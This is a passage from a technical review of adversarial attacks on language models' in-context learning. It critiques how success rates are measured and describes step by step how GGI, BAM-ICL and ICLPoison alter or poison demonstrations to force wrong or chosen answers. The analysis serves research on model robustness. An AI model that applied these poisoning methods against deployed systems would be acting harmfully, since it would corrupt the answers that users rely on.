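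TASR is a ratio of averages, so demonstration sets with high clean accuracy count for more. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45% with one set and from 50% to 45% with another, the relative falls are 50% and 10%. Their average is 30%, but TASR is 36%.

Even if c were always zero, ASR and TASR would not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when a difference between two success rates is evidence that one attack is stronger or one system safer. They treat each observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which cases the test samples from, and what the attacker knows and may do. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities ("conceptual coherence") and the tests measure those probabilities accurately ("measurement validity"). Their analogy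 is a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would be unfair however many patients it included.

advICL's ASR estimates how often an attacker who knows the query can find some edit that spoils the answer. TASR estimates the average loss of accuracy from demonstrations that the attacker finished before the query arrived. Chouldechova and colleagues also stress that a success rate depends on how the experimenter combines repeated attempts. advICL may try hundreds of edits on one query and stops at the first success, whereas a reusable set gets one attempt at each unseen query. The gap between 97.72% and 72.32% therefore mixes the cost of not knowing the query with a change in the number of attempts.

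Other papers define ASR differently. Chu and colleagues define it as the percentage of manipulated demonstrations that produce malicious behaviour, which is hard to apply because a prompt with 12 altered demonstrations still yields only one answer. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. On SST-2, their attack succeeds 37% to 47% of the time against four OPT models with three demonstrations, but a separate test with four demonstrations gives 93% for an OPT model. The extra demonstration cannot explain the gap, since 12 demonstrations gave only 42% to 53%. Zhou and colleagues plot ASR in their tests of transfer between demonstration sets, but they give a formula only for a different task, where success means that the model does not refuse a request.

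### How close the model comes to guessing

Dividing by clean accuracy treats zero as the natural end point of an attack. For a fixed demonstration set, a more natural end point is guessing. If the demonstrations destroyed everything the model knew about the task, it would pick among the m permitted labels at random and be right 1/m of the time. The alternative is to ask how much of the distance from clean accuracy to guessing the attack covered:

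share of distance = (clean accuracy − attack accuracy) / (clean accuracy − 1/m)

Wang and colleagues do not report this share. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from their eight-shot accuracies for Transferable-advICL. All figures except the number of labels are percentages.

| Task | Labels | Guessing | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | TASR | Share of distance to guessing |
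|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 50.0 | 93.65 | 55.30 | 41 | 88 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 7.1 | 78.55 | 21.74 | 72 | 80 |
| TREC | 6 | 16.7 | 59.40 | 29.65 | 50 | 70 |
| RTE | 2 | 50.0 | 63.89 | 57.72 | 10 | 44 |

The attack was much more effective on DBpedia than on SST-2 when measured by TASR, but slightly more effective on SST-2 when measured by distance to guessing. The ranking changes because a model that guesses on SST-2 still gets half of the reviews right, so TASR cannot exceed 47% there unless accuracy drops below guessing. The corresponding limits are 91% on DBpedia, 72% on TREC and 22% on RTE.

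RTE comes last on both scales, but the attack covered 44% of the distance from clean accuracy to guessing, a good deal more than one would expect from a TASR of 10%. That 44% is the least certain figure in the column, because clean accuracy on RTE was only about 14 points above guessing. A three-point error in accuracy under attack would move the RTE share by 22 points and the SST-2 share by only seven.

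Accuracy can also fall below chance, and the meaning of such a score depends on how the experimenter determines the model's answers. If the model must choose between two labels, an accuracy of 20% means that it can still tell the reviews apart but has the labels reversed, since swapping every answer would give 80%. He et al. report 18.5% for Llama2-7B on SST-2 after poisoning the demonstrations with synonyms. Their search only tries to disturb the model's internal state, so such a thorough reversal would be surprising. But they define the prediction as the output that the model generates, not as the highest-scoring permitted label. Any output that was not a label would count as wrong, and enough of it could push accuracy well below 50% without any reversal. If that explains the 18.5%, their results should not be compared with a 50% baseline.

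A random guesser's score on a two-label test varies around 50%. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, treat the number of correct guesses on n queries as a binomial variable. On 100 two-label queries, the guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of five points. This variation matters when researchers try many prompts on the same queries and report the best. The best of ten guessers on 100 queries scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 queries, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that score. Yauney and Mimno tested six compressed language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The chosen prompt beat the usual guessing baseline in 255 of 288 cases, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best of the same number of guessers.

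When an attacker selects the worst prompt instead of the best, the same selection effect makes the measured accuracy too low. If ten demonstration sets each reduced the model to guessing, the lowest accuracy among them on 100 two-label queries would average 42.5%. The distortion is much larger with only a handful of sample queries. Transferable-advICL compares up to 45 demonstration sets on 15 sample queries. If the model guessed independently between two labels with each of 45 sets, the lowest accuracy on 15 queries would average about 22%. This is only a rough guide, since each set in the real search builds on earlier ones, but it shows why accuracy on the sample queries is a poor measure of the damage to new ones.

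### A confused model and a constant answer

A model with accuracy near 50% isn't necessarily guessing. The invented example below uses a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews.

| Demonstrations | Positive reviews: answered Positive | Positive reviews: answered Negative | Negative reviews: answered Positive | Negative reviews: answered Negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
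| Attack 1: the model guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Attack 2: the model always answers "Positive" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Both attacks have a TASR of 44%, and both reduce the model's accuracy to chance. But the second attack makes the model more accurate on positive reviews while causing it to misclassify every negative one. A seller with many bad reviews would therefore find the second attack much more useful.

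Accuracy per class separates them. For a label c, it is

accuracy on c = (queries with true label c that the model answers c) / (all queries with true label c)

A targeted attack on a two-label task succeeds when accuracy approaches 100% on inputs whose true label is the attacker's chosen one and 0% on the others. Zhou and colleagues report that, with eight clean demonstrations from SST-2, LLaMA3.1-8b correctly classified 97.4% of positive and 81.0% of negative reviews. Their attack changed these figures to 100% and 0%. If the two classes count equally, average accuracy fell from 89.2% to 50%, which gives a TASR of only 44% even though the attack achieved its goal completely. The table of eight-shot results lists a similar score of 41%.

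With more than two labels, accuracy per class does not fully show whether an attack makes the model choose the target label every time. When Zhou and colleagues attacked GPT2-XL on four news topics with eight shots, accuracy was 100% on the target topic, technology, and 0% on the other three. The average is 25%, the same as guessing would give. The model never chose the right label for the other three topics, but it may have chosen wrong labels other than "technology" for some of those articles. Checking this requires the share of non-technology articles that the model labelled "technology", or the full table of true labels against answers.

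The mix of classes in the test also affects the scores. If 80% of the reviews in the invented example were positive, attack 2 would leave accuracy at 80%, for a TASR of 11%. If only 20% were positive, accuracy would be 20% and TASR 78%, even though the demonstrations and the model's behaviour would be the same. The guessing model would stay at about 50% accuracy in both cases. Averaging the accuracies of the classes with equal weight removes this dependence, but still gives 50% for both attacks.

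### When the answer is a number

ASR and TASR require answers that are simply right or wrong. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied small transformers that they trained to do linear regression from examples. Each demonstration pairs a list of 20 numbers, x, with the value y = w · x. The weights w are the same throughout a prompt, and the model has to predict y for the query without being told what they are. Since predictions can miss by any amount, the researchers measure two average squared errors over B prompts:

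ground truth error = (1/B) Σ (ŷ_i − y_clean)²

targeted attack error = (1/B) Σ (ŷ_i − y_bad)²

Here ŷ_i is the prediction for prompt i, y_clean is the true value for that prompt, and y_bad is the value the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds if the ground truth error is large, and a hijacking succeeds if the targeted error is small. Suppose the true value is 2 and the attacker wants 10. A prediction of 10 has a ground truth error of 64 and a targeted error of 0. A prediction of −6 has the same ground truth error but a targeted error of 256, so the attacker has done as much damage without getting the intended answer.

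The distinction turned out to matter for transfer between models. Anwar and colleagues derived adversarial demonstrations for a simplified one-layer transformer and tried them on transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. The ground truth error was large, but so was the targeted error. The damage carried over to the new models, while the attacker's control over the answer did not. (They made each attack for a known query, so this is evidence about model transfer, not query transfer.)

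Targeted error needs a baseline as well, just as accuracy needs a comparison with guessing. Anwar and colleagues set the target to

y_bad = (1 − α) w · x + α w⊥ · x

where w⊥ is a set of weights at right angles to the true ones and α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the target is from the truth. A model that ignored the attack and answered perfectly would still have a targeted error, and this error grows with α². At small α it is close to zero, so a small targeted error is evidence of hijacking only when the target is far from the truth.

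### What a sound transfer test needs

These problems suggest five requirements for a test of query transfer.

1. The test queries should play no part in making the demonstrations or in choosing among finished sets. An attacker who wants to pick the best of several sets needs a third group of queries for that.
2. The test should use several demonstration sets and compare each with its own clean version on the same queries. If accuracy varied between sets with a standard deviation of ten points, an average over five sets would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many queries the researchers ran.
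3. A control should make the same number of edits, of the same kind and within the same limits, but at random. Otherwise, there is no way to tell how much of the damage comes from the search and how much from careless-looking text.
4. The results should include the variation between demonstration sets, not just the uncertainty from the number of queries.
5. The results should show accuracy for each class, or better, the full table of true labels against answers.

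The next table checks the four main papers against this list.

| Requirement | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | He and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test queries | Apparently; 15 sample queries, number of test queries not given | Yes; 2 or 4 sample queries, 1,000 test queries | Yes; a dummy query for the attack, the test data for evaluation | Yes; training data for the budget, the full test set for evaluation |
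| Several demonstration sets | Yes, number not given | Five random draws | Five runs with random draws | Multiple runs for the budget |
| Random edits of equal size | No | No | No; random labels instead | No; an even split of the same budget instead |
| Variation | Only when varying the number of sample queries | No | Standard errors | Margins for the main success rates, but not for all the others |
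| Results by class | No | Yes | No | No |

Missing error margins matter less when the difference is large. Zhou and colleagues average over five repeats without giving the spread, but their change from 81% to 0% on negative reviews is far too large to be noise. Smaller differences are harder to judge. With three demonstrations on SST-2, Chu and colleagues report a success rate of 36.85 ± 3.38% against OPT-30B, compared with 29.34 ± 2.91% when they divide the same budget evenly among the demonstrations. The gap between these two ranges is only about 1.2 percentage points.

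None of the four papers uses random edits as a control, and their other comparisons do not replace one. In tests by He and colleagues, random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.6% to 82.1%, but this measures the effect of wrong labels, not of altered text. In their classification tests, Zhou and colleagues compare their method with three other attacks, all of which also search for harmful edits. Chu and colleagues compare their method with a version that splits the budget evenly, but both versions choose their edits by gradient, so the comparison isolates the benefit of dividing the budget well. In-context accuracy is sensitive even to harmless changes in format and wording, as Yauney and Mimno note, so random edits might account for much of the smaller drops. The control would take little compute, because random edits need no search.

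## Forcing one chosen answer whatever the query

Transferable-advICL succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. An attacker who wants the same answer to every query, such as "Positive" for every film review, has an easier task in one respect, because the demonstrations can push the model in the same direction each time. Zhou and colleagues designed Greedy Gradient-guided Injection (GGI) for this purpose. They first posted the paper in 2023 and added results for the newer LLaMA3.1-8b in a 2025 revision. Chu and colleagues presented another gradient-based attack, BAM-ICL, at NeurIPS in 2025. In BAM-ICL, the attacker must alter the demonstrations one at a time, without seeing the later ones or the query.

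### How GGI chooses its words

GGI adds one or two tokens to the end of each demonstration's input and changes nothing else. The additions are ordinary words that don't fit the sentence, so a spelling checker would miss them. If δ_i is the addition to demonstration i, the altered set is

C′ = {I, s(x₁ + δ₁, y₁), ..., s(x_N + δ_N, y_N)}

and the search looks for additions that minimise

L = −log P( V(y_T) | C′, s(x, _) )

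Here x is a sample query and y_T is the label the attacker wants. The loss is low when the model gives that label a high probability.

Trying every possible token would be far too slow. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so with one added token in each of eight demonstrations there are 256,000 possible single replacements, and each would need its own run of the model. GGI uses the gradient to narrow down which replacements to try.

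1. For each added token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token. This gives a rough estimate, for the whole vocabulary at once, of how much each replacement would lower the loss. Keep the k most promising replacements.
2. Build a batch of candidate sets by drawing replacements at random from these shortlists.
3. Run the model on every candidate in the batch, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
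4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The estimate in step 1 treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for tiny changes. Replacing a word is a larger change, so step 3 checks the real loss. The random draws in step 2 help the search escape sets that no obvious replacement would improve. On GPT2-XL with eight shots, the loss fell quickly and steadily under GGI. It went up and down under Greedy and Square, two searches that have the same goal but don't use gradients. Greedy looks through the vocabulary for the token that lowers the loss most, and Square tries random changes and keeps the best.

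GGI used only two to four sample queries, compared with 15 for Transferable-advICL, and a fixed target may explain why so few are enough. Let g(x) be the model's score for "Positive" minus its score for "Negative" on review x, and suppose the added words raise this difference by about the same amount, s, for every review. The model then answers "Positive" whenever

g(x) + s > 0

If a search makes s large enough, the model will label every negative review positive, and one or two negative reviews are enough to measure the search's progress. In practice s surely varies from review to review, but it only needs to be large enough for each one. An attack meant to cause any wrong answer can't rely on a single large shift, because it must raise the difference for negative reviews and lower it for positive ones.

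### Accuracy on negative reviews

In the film-review tests, the target answer was "Positive", so the damage appears in the accuracy on negative reviews. The table gives this accuracy for SST-2, in percent.

| Model | 2 shots, clean | 2 shots, GGI | 8 shots, clean | 8 shots, GGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 52.2 | 1.2 | 69.0 | 0.0 |
| OPT-6.7b | 87.8 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-7b | 86.3 | 0.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 |
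| LLaMA3.1-8b | 86.0 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 0.0 |

On the three older models, accuracy on positive reviews rose to 100% at both prompt lengths. GPT2-XL already favoured "Positive" with clean demonstrations, so the attack only had to strengthen that bias. But OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-7b favoured "Negative", getting more negative reviews right than positive ones, and GGI overcame that bias too.

LLaMA3.1-8b was the exception with two demonstrations, where its accuracy on negative reviews fell by less than 13 points. With eight, the attack succeeded completely. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model easier to hijack. As in the 2023 experiment, however, the perturbation budget applies to each demonstration, so eight demonstrations carry four times as many adversarial words as two. Testing eight demonstrations with words added to only two of them would help separate the effect of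 more demonstrations from that of more adversarial words, though in practice a long prompt helps the attacker either way.

On GPT2-XL with two shots, the Greedy search left accuracy at 100% on positive reviews and 10.8% on negative ones. If every answer was one of the two labels, the model answered "Positive" to all of the positive reviews and 89.2% of the negative ones, or 94.6% overall. That is exactly the published attack success rate (ASR), and other rows match in the same way. The ASR here is therefore the share of all test queries that receive the target label, including queries for which that label is correct. A model that got everything right would have an ASR of 50% on film reviews and 25% on the four news topics.

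With eight shots, GPT2-XL called every news article "technology", since its ASR was 100%. Its accuracy alone, 100% on technology and 0% on the other topics, did not establish this. Four labels are harder to override than two, and LLaMA-7b, with an ASR of 77.9%, still classified 56.0% of sports articles correctly. GGI failed on Vicuna, a 2023 model, where its ASR was only 15.0%. That is lower than an unharmed model would have, although it was the highest among the four attacks tried on Vicuna.

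### Typing errors as a baseline

Zhou and colleagues compare GGI with an imitation of the 2023 attack, built with the same toolkit, TextAttack. The imitation replaces characters with their neighbours on the keyboard to try to reverse the model's answers. With eight altered demonstrations from SST-2, LLaMA3.1-8b still classified 85.8% of negative reviews correctly, slightly more than the 81.0% with clean demonstrations.

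The next table shows the ASR for the older models with eight shots on SST-2. A figure near 50% means the attack did little or nothing to steer the model towards "Positive".

| Model | Typing errors | Square | Greedy | GGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 89.0 | 94.2 | 99.9 | 100 |
| LLaMA-7b | 95.4 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Vicuna | 54.4 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| LLaMA-13b | 54.8 | 56.2 | 100 | 100 |

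Typing errors failed on older models as well as on LLaMA3.1-8b, so the pattern isn't explained by newer models having trained on more text and being able to handle misspellings. The attack also failed on Vicuna and LLaMA-13b, and on OPT-6.7b it left accuracy on negative reviews at 89.4%, against 93.0% with clean demonstrations. All three models are about as old as LLaMA-7b, on which typing errors worked very well. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since OPT-6.7b is no larger than LLaMA-7b. On the smaller OPT-2.7b, typing errors cut accuracy on negative reviews from 76.4% to 7.2%.

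The difference in goals is a better explanation, but still a partial one. The typing-error attack has to push answers in both directions, while GGI has to push them in only one. Yet Greedy and Square have the same goal as GGI, and both were far less effective than GGI on LLaMA3.1-8b with eight shots and barely had an effect on Vicuna. So the gradient-guided search must also matter, at least on models whose answers are harder to change.

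The baseline is also weaker than the original 2023 attack, which could replace whole words as well as change characters, so the test does not show how well the full attack would work on LLaMA3.1-8b. It does show that a few typing errors in the examples are not enough.

Typing errors did work on LLaMA-7b, where they led the model to label 95.4% of all the reviews "Positive", even though the attack had no fixed target. If about half of the reviews are positive, accuracy must be close to 50%. This supports the guess that Transferable-advICL had also mostly pushed the same model towards one label in the 2023 results, which put its accuracy at 55% to 57% on this dataset.

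An early draft of the GGI paper included a control, omitted from the later version, that used words drawn at random from the vocabulary, with no search. Random words hardly affected OPT-6.7b with eight shots on SST-2. On LLaMA-7b, however, they reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 31.7%, and on the other film-review dataset, Rotten Tomatoes, from 97.8% to 7.5%. Those accuracies alone don't show a successful hijacking, because the ASRs were 44.5% and 40.5%, below the 50% of an unharmed model. The accuracies and ASRs are consistent only if LLaMA-7b often gave neither label, in at least a quarter of cases on SST-2. Random words can evidently stop an old model from doing the task, but the search is needed to make it give the attacker's answer.

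### Reusing the learned words

GGI's words also work in new demonstration sets, and words learned on Rotten Tomatoes work on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues show these results only in a chart, and its attack success rates should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, not zero.

The reuse shows that the words don't depend much on the reviews they follow. Someone who had learned eight such words could attach them to new reviews without running the search again, and a user who replaced the reviews but kept the added words would still be vulnerable. The experiment doesn't show whether the words would still work with a different template.

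The reuse tests do not cover other models. GGI needs the weights of the model it attacks, and each model's results come from an attack on that model. A publisher who supplies a model together with its demonstrations would have those weights, but the tests do not show how the words would affect a model whose weights the attacker has never had.

### Altering demonstrations as they arrive

GGI works on the whole demonstration set at once and can revisit any word until the last round. Chu and colleagues instead consider an attacker who sees demonstrations in a stream and can alter each one only before the next arrives. The attacker has a total perturbation budget ε and must decide how much to use at each position without knowing what comes later.

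BAM-ICL learns this division in advance. The attacker collects demonstrations from the same kind of data, puts them in a prompt with a query whose answer is known, and lets a gradient search alter all of them together so as to raise the loss on the correct answer. The search moves the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words inside the model. If e_i is the original embedding of demonstration i and δ_i is the change to it, the share of the budget for position i is

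γ_i = ( ‖δ_i‖ / ‖e_i‖ ) / Σ_j ( ‖δ_j‖ / ‖e_j‖ )

The numerator measures how far the search moved demonstration i relative to its original size. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one. If three demonstrations had relative changes of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%, compared with a third each under an even split. Chu and colleagues average the shares over several runs and call the result a budget profile.

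The attacker then handles each real demonstration as it arrives.

1. Look up the share for this position and set the limit ε_i = γ_i · ε.
2. Pick the words to change, up to three in the main experiments. These are the words whose embeddings a short gradient search moves furthest.
3. Move the embeddings in the direction that raises the model's loss, without exceeding ε_i.
4. Turn the result back into text. Among real words within the limit, take the k nearest to the altered embedding, and choose the one that raises the loss most.
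5. Leave the demonstration as it is and wait for the next.

Steps 3 and 4 raise a loss, which must be computed against a correct answer, but the procedure doesn't specify which one. The advance search uses the answer to the query, but the attacker alters the real demonstrations before the query arrives. The attacker could instead use the current demonstration's own label or the answer to a sample query. The pseudocode for picking words uses a label, presumably the demonstration's own, so the first option seems more likely.

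Chu and colleagues say they aim to steer the model to outputs that the attacker specifies, but their objective, as written, only raises the loss on the correct answer, so the attack is untargeted. With two labels, the wrong answer is whichever label is incorrect for that query. Without accuracy for each class, we cannot tell whether BAM-ICL forces one label across queries, as GGI does.

### What the learned division adds

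The table shows success rates in percent with 12 demonstrations. OLID is a dataset of social media posts that the model must classify as offensive or not. In the last column, the attacker alters all the demonstrations together, as in the advance search.

| Model | Dataset | Even split | BAM-ICL | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | SST-2 | 41.6 | 52.7 | 74.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | AG News | 22.7 | 30.7 | 43.3 |
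| OPT-1.3B | OLID | 31.6 | 41.0 | 57.4 |
| OPT-30B | SST-2 | 31.9 | 42.1 | 62.3 |
| OPT-30B | AG News | 18.9 | 25.3 | 37.5 |
| OPT-30B | OLID | 25.4 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

The learned division beat the even split by 6 to 11 points in every row, which closes a little over a third of the gap between the even split and altering everything at once. The attack was also less successful on the larger model. Zhou and colleagues found the same for GGI when they compared two sizes of OPT.

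The rest of the gap is not due only to working one demonstration at a time. As the algorithms are written, the joint search limits the length of the combined change, √(Σ‖δ_i‖²), whereas the step-by-step attack limits the sum of the separate changes' lengths. With 12 equal changes, the joint search could make each one about 3.5 times as large for the same ε. The joint search also has a query and its answer in the prompt. If that was the test query, the attacker knew the query, and the 74.7% is more comparable to advICL's success rate than to a measure of query transfer.

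In the main results, clean accuracy is exactly 2.00 points higher with 12 demonstrations than with 3 for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a regular difference. The code is public, so other researchers can check the figures. Until they do, the ordering of the three attacks is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

Chu and colleagues also report accuracy on four tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, for an OPT model of unstated size. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 39.6% under BAM-ICL and to 54.6% under an even split. On RTE, it fell from 52.4% to 33.4%. Wang and colleagues had lowered RTE accuracy by only about six points with eight shots, though on another model and with tighter limits on changes in meaning. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in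 two sentences, accuracy was practically the same under BAM-ICL's learned division (40.1%) as under the even split (40.2%).

All four tasks have two possible answers, and accuracy under BAM-ICL was between 33.4% and 40.1% on each. A model whose answers were unrelated to the inputs would score about 50%, so either the model often gave an answer outside the permitted two, or it had learned from the demonstrations to swap them. The published examples of altered text make the second explanation plausible. In one film review, "funny" becomes "tragic" but the label stays "positive", while a scathing review becomes praise and keeps the label "negative". Chu and colleagues selected and edited these examples for display, so the examples may not be typical. If they are, the attack in effect mislabels the demonstrations by changing the inputs instead of the labels.

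That would make it much less stealthy than its scores suggest. Stealth is measured by the cosine similarity between the original and altered text, which detects such changes poorly because words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. A person reading the demonstrations would see at once that the labels were wrong. GGI's additions look odder, and a filter for improbable text would catch them more easily, but the original review still matches its label. On AG News with four demonstrations, Chu and colleagues found GGI slightly more successful than BAM-ICL.

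They also trained a small transformer on linear regression and altered the first 19 examples in each prompt. The prediction error on later inputs rose faster when the division of changes among those examples was learned than when it was even. This test shows more cleanly that position matters, because the task is purely numerical and the attack does not have to convert embeddings back into words.

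The learned division saves computing time only if the attacker reuses it. Per demonstration, the step-by-step stage takes 41% as long as altering everything together, but including the time needed to learn the division raises the total to 109%.

### Whose gradients BAM-ICL uses

Chu and colleagues describe their access as black-box, but the gradients they use seem to come from the attacked model itself. The two are compatible only if the gradients come from a stand-in model, and the paper names none. The search done in advance uses the loss of M, the model under attack. The appendix shows a separate budget profile for each model and says the differences justify learning one for each. In discussing transfer, the paper refers to trying the demonstrations on models other than "the original victim model".

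If so, the success rates in the main table are for a white-box attacker, as GGI's are. The transfer tests, in which the attacker prepares demonstrations on an open model and uses them on another, indicate what a black-box attacker could achieve.

### Transfer to other models

For the main transfer test, Chu and colleagues made adversarial demonstrations on OPT-1.3B and gave them to the larger OPT-13B and to Llama 2. The table shows how far the success rate fell. The paper gives no units, but the drops are presumably in percentage points.

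| Dataset | OPT-13B, 4 shots | OPT-13B, 8 shots | Llama 2, 4 shots | Llama 2, 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| AG News | 8.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| OLID | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 5.7 |

Whether these losses are small depends on the starting success rate, which the table omits. Elsewhere, the appendix gives success rates of 48.1% on SST-2 and 25.8% on AG News for OPT-1.3B with four demonstrations and the loosest limits. Subtracting the losses from these rates suggests that the transferred demonstrations would succeed about 42% of the time against Llama 2 on SST-2. The loss there is minor, since demonstrations made for Llama2-7B succeed 43.3% of the time. The loss is serious on AG News, where the transferred demonstrations would succeed only about 15% of the time, compared with 23.2% for those made for Llama2-7B.

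The same calculation suggests that the transferred demonstrations would succeed about 47% of the time for OPT-13B on SST-2, which is odd because those made for OPT-13B itself succeed 42.9% of the time. The paper describes the transferred demonstrations as "selected". If the researchers picked ones that had already worked well, the starting rate was higher than 48.1% and this calculation understates their success, but the test is then also weaker evidence about an average attack.

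Chu and colleagues' most striking claim is that their attack transfers to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is by far the largest model in the study. They queried it through its public interface, using demonstrations made for SST-2 on an OPT model, and report a "similar ASR". They give no figure, number of queries or clean accuracy, so the result is only a lead to follow up. It would be less surprising if the altered demonstrations were in effect mislabelled, since any model that learned from them would learn the wrong lesson. Anwar and colleagues, whose attacks were purely numerical, found that control over the answer transferred poorly between small trained transformers.

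Chu and colleagues also transferred the budget profile alone, using the shares learned on OPT with 12 demonstrations to attack GPT2-XL. With four demonstrations and one changed word in each, the success rate was 61% on OPT and 51% on GPT2-XL. With three changed words in each, it was 93% on both. They conclude that the profile generalises well, which seems to conflict with their argument that each model needs its own. The test can't show which claim is right, because it doesn't include attacks on GPT2-XL with a profile learned on that model or with an even split. When changing three words per demonstration is enough to succeed 93% of the time, the division of the budget may not matter much.

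## Poisoning the pool from which demonstrations are drawn

Someone who contributes examples to a shared pool has even less control than the attacker in BAM-ICL, who knows that each altered demonstration will be used. A contributor doesn't know which examples the system will pick for a prompt, in what order, or what query will follow. ICLPoison, which He and colleagues designed for this setting, therefore edits each example separately, aiming to make it disruptive in any prompt.

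### Disturbing the hidden states

ICLPoison, by He and colleagues, targets the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token, because the attacker has no query and therefore no particular answer to corrupt. The attack uses the hidden states of the last token in the prompt, just before the model answers. Earlier research found that these states encode the task the model infers from the demonstrations, so changing them should interfere with the task itself.

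In a preliminary test of this idea, described in the 2024 version of the paper, He and colleagues added random noise directly to the hidden states of Llama2-7B while it classified SST-2 film reviews with five demonstrations. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times that of the states themselves. Noise in every layer reduced accuracy more than noise in the single layer that best captured the task. This is unsurprising, since adding noise to every layer means more noise in total, but it led the researchers to an objective that covers all layers.

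Let h_l(x) be the hidden state at layer l when the prompt consists of example x and a dummy query. If x′ is the edited example, the change at layer l is

d_l = ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖

and the attacker looks for the permitted edit that maximises

min over l of d_l

Dividing each state by its length leaves only its direction, so the change is 0 if the two states point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Because the score takes the minimum over layers, it equals the change in the least affected layer. In a three-layer model, an edit with changes of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 would score 0.1 and rank below an edit with a change of 0.3 in every layer.

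The dummy query can be any text from the same task, and the attacker doesn't need its label. However, the objective is only indirectly related to wrong answers. Swapping one clean review for another also changes the hidden states, usually without making the model fail at the task. He et al. don't report how large these ordinary changes are, so their evidence for the objective comes from the accuracy results.

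### Three ways of editing an example

ICLPoison comes in three versions, each limited to five changes per example.

- **Synonyms.** The search deletes each word in turn and measures how far the hidden states move. It picks the five words with the largest effect. For each one, it tries words with similar GloVe embeddings, which are vectors based on the company that words keep, and uses the one that moves the hidden states most.
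- **Characters.** The search does the same with single characters. A replacement can be a letter, a digit, a punctuation mark or a space.
- **Suffix.** The search leaves the text intact and adds five tokens at the end, choosing them one at a time.

Words with similar embeddings are not always synonyms. In one published example, the attack changed "crude oil" to "coarse oil" and "United States" to "West States" in a news item. Changing five words can also alter much of a short text. Sentences in CoLA, a dataset about grammatical acceptability, average 10.4 tokens, so the synonym version may rewrite about half of each one. The attack did at least as much damage on AG News, where items average 62.4 tokens and it changed a much smaller share of the text.

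Editing one SST-2 review took 343 seconds with synonyms, 197 with characters and 571 with a suffix. Editing 1,000 reviews with synonyms would take about four days at that rate, and the attacker can do all the editing in advance.

### Accuracy with every example altered

In the main tests, He and colleagues altered the whole pool and drew five examples at random. The table shows the accuracy of Llama2-7B in percent, with attacks made on the same model. Emo contains Twitter messages labelled by emotion, and Poem contains lines of verse labelled by sentiment.

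| Dataset | Labels | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| CoLA | 2 | 63.8 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 13.6 |
| Emo | 4 | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
| Poem | 3 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| AG News | 4 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |

Five other open models, with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results. The edits did far more harm than giving the examples random labels.

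Every accuracy under attack is lower than random guessing among the labels would give, probably because many of the model's outputs were not labels. If so, the attack mostly stopped the model from giving a label instead of making it give the wrong one, and a program that expected "Positive" or "Negative" would detect the failure immediately.

The attacker does not need to know the prompt's format. The search used a template with an arrow between input and label. The synonym version still reduced SST-2 accuracy to about 18% with two other templates. The number of demonstrations also mattered little, as accuracy under the same attack was 14.3% with three and 19.3% with seven.

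### When the attacker controls part of the pool

A contributor would normally control only some of the examples. If a share p of the pool is poisoned and the system draws five examples at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about

1 − (1 − p)⁵

The table sets this chance beside the measured accuracy of Llama2-7B on SST-2. All figures are percentages.

| Share of pool poisoned | Chance of at least one in the prompt | Accuracy, synonyms | Accuracy, characters | Accuracy, suffix |
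|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 10 | 41 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 73.2 |
| 20 | 67 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| 50 | 97 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |

With a tenth of the pool poisoned, the synonym version lowered performance by 13 points on average. Prompts without a poisoned example should have lost nothing, so the 41% with at least one must have lost about 32 points on average. Most of those contained only one. Five poisoned examples lowered performance by 70 points, or 14 per example, so the first one seems to do about twice the average damage.

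This calculation assumes that the researchers drew new examples for every query. If they drew one set per run, the figures for a partly poisoned pool come from only five sets and could easily be off by several points. The 2024 version reported smaller losses for the same model and dataset: just over 7% when a tenth of the pool was poisoned and 15% when a fifth was.

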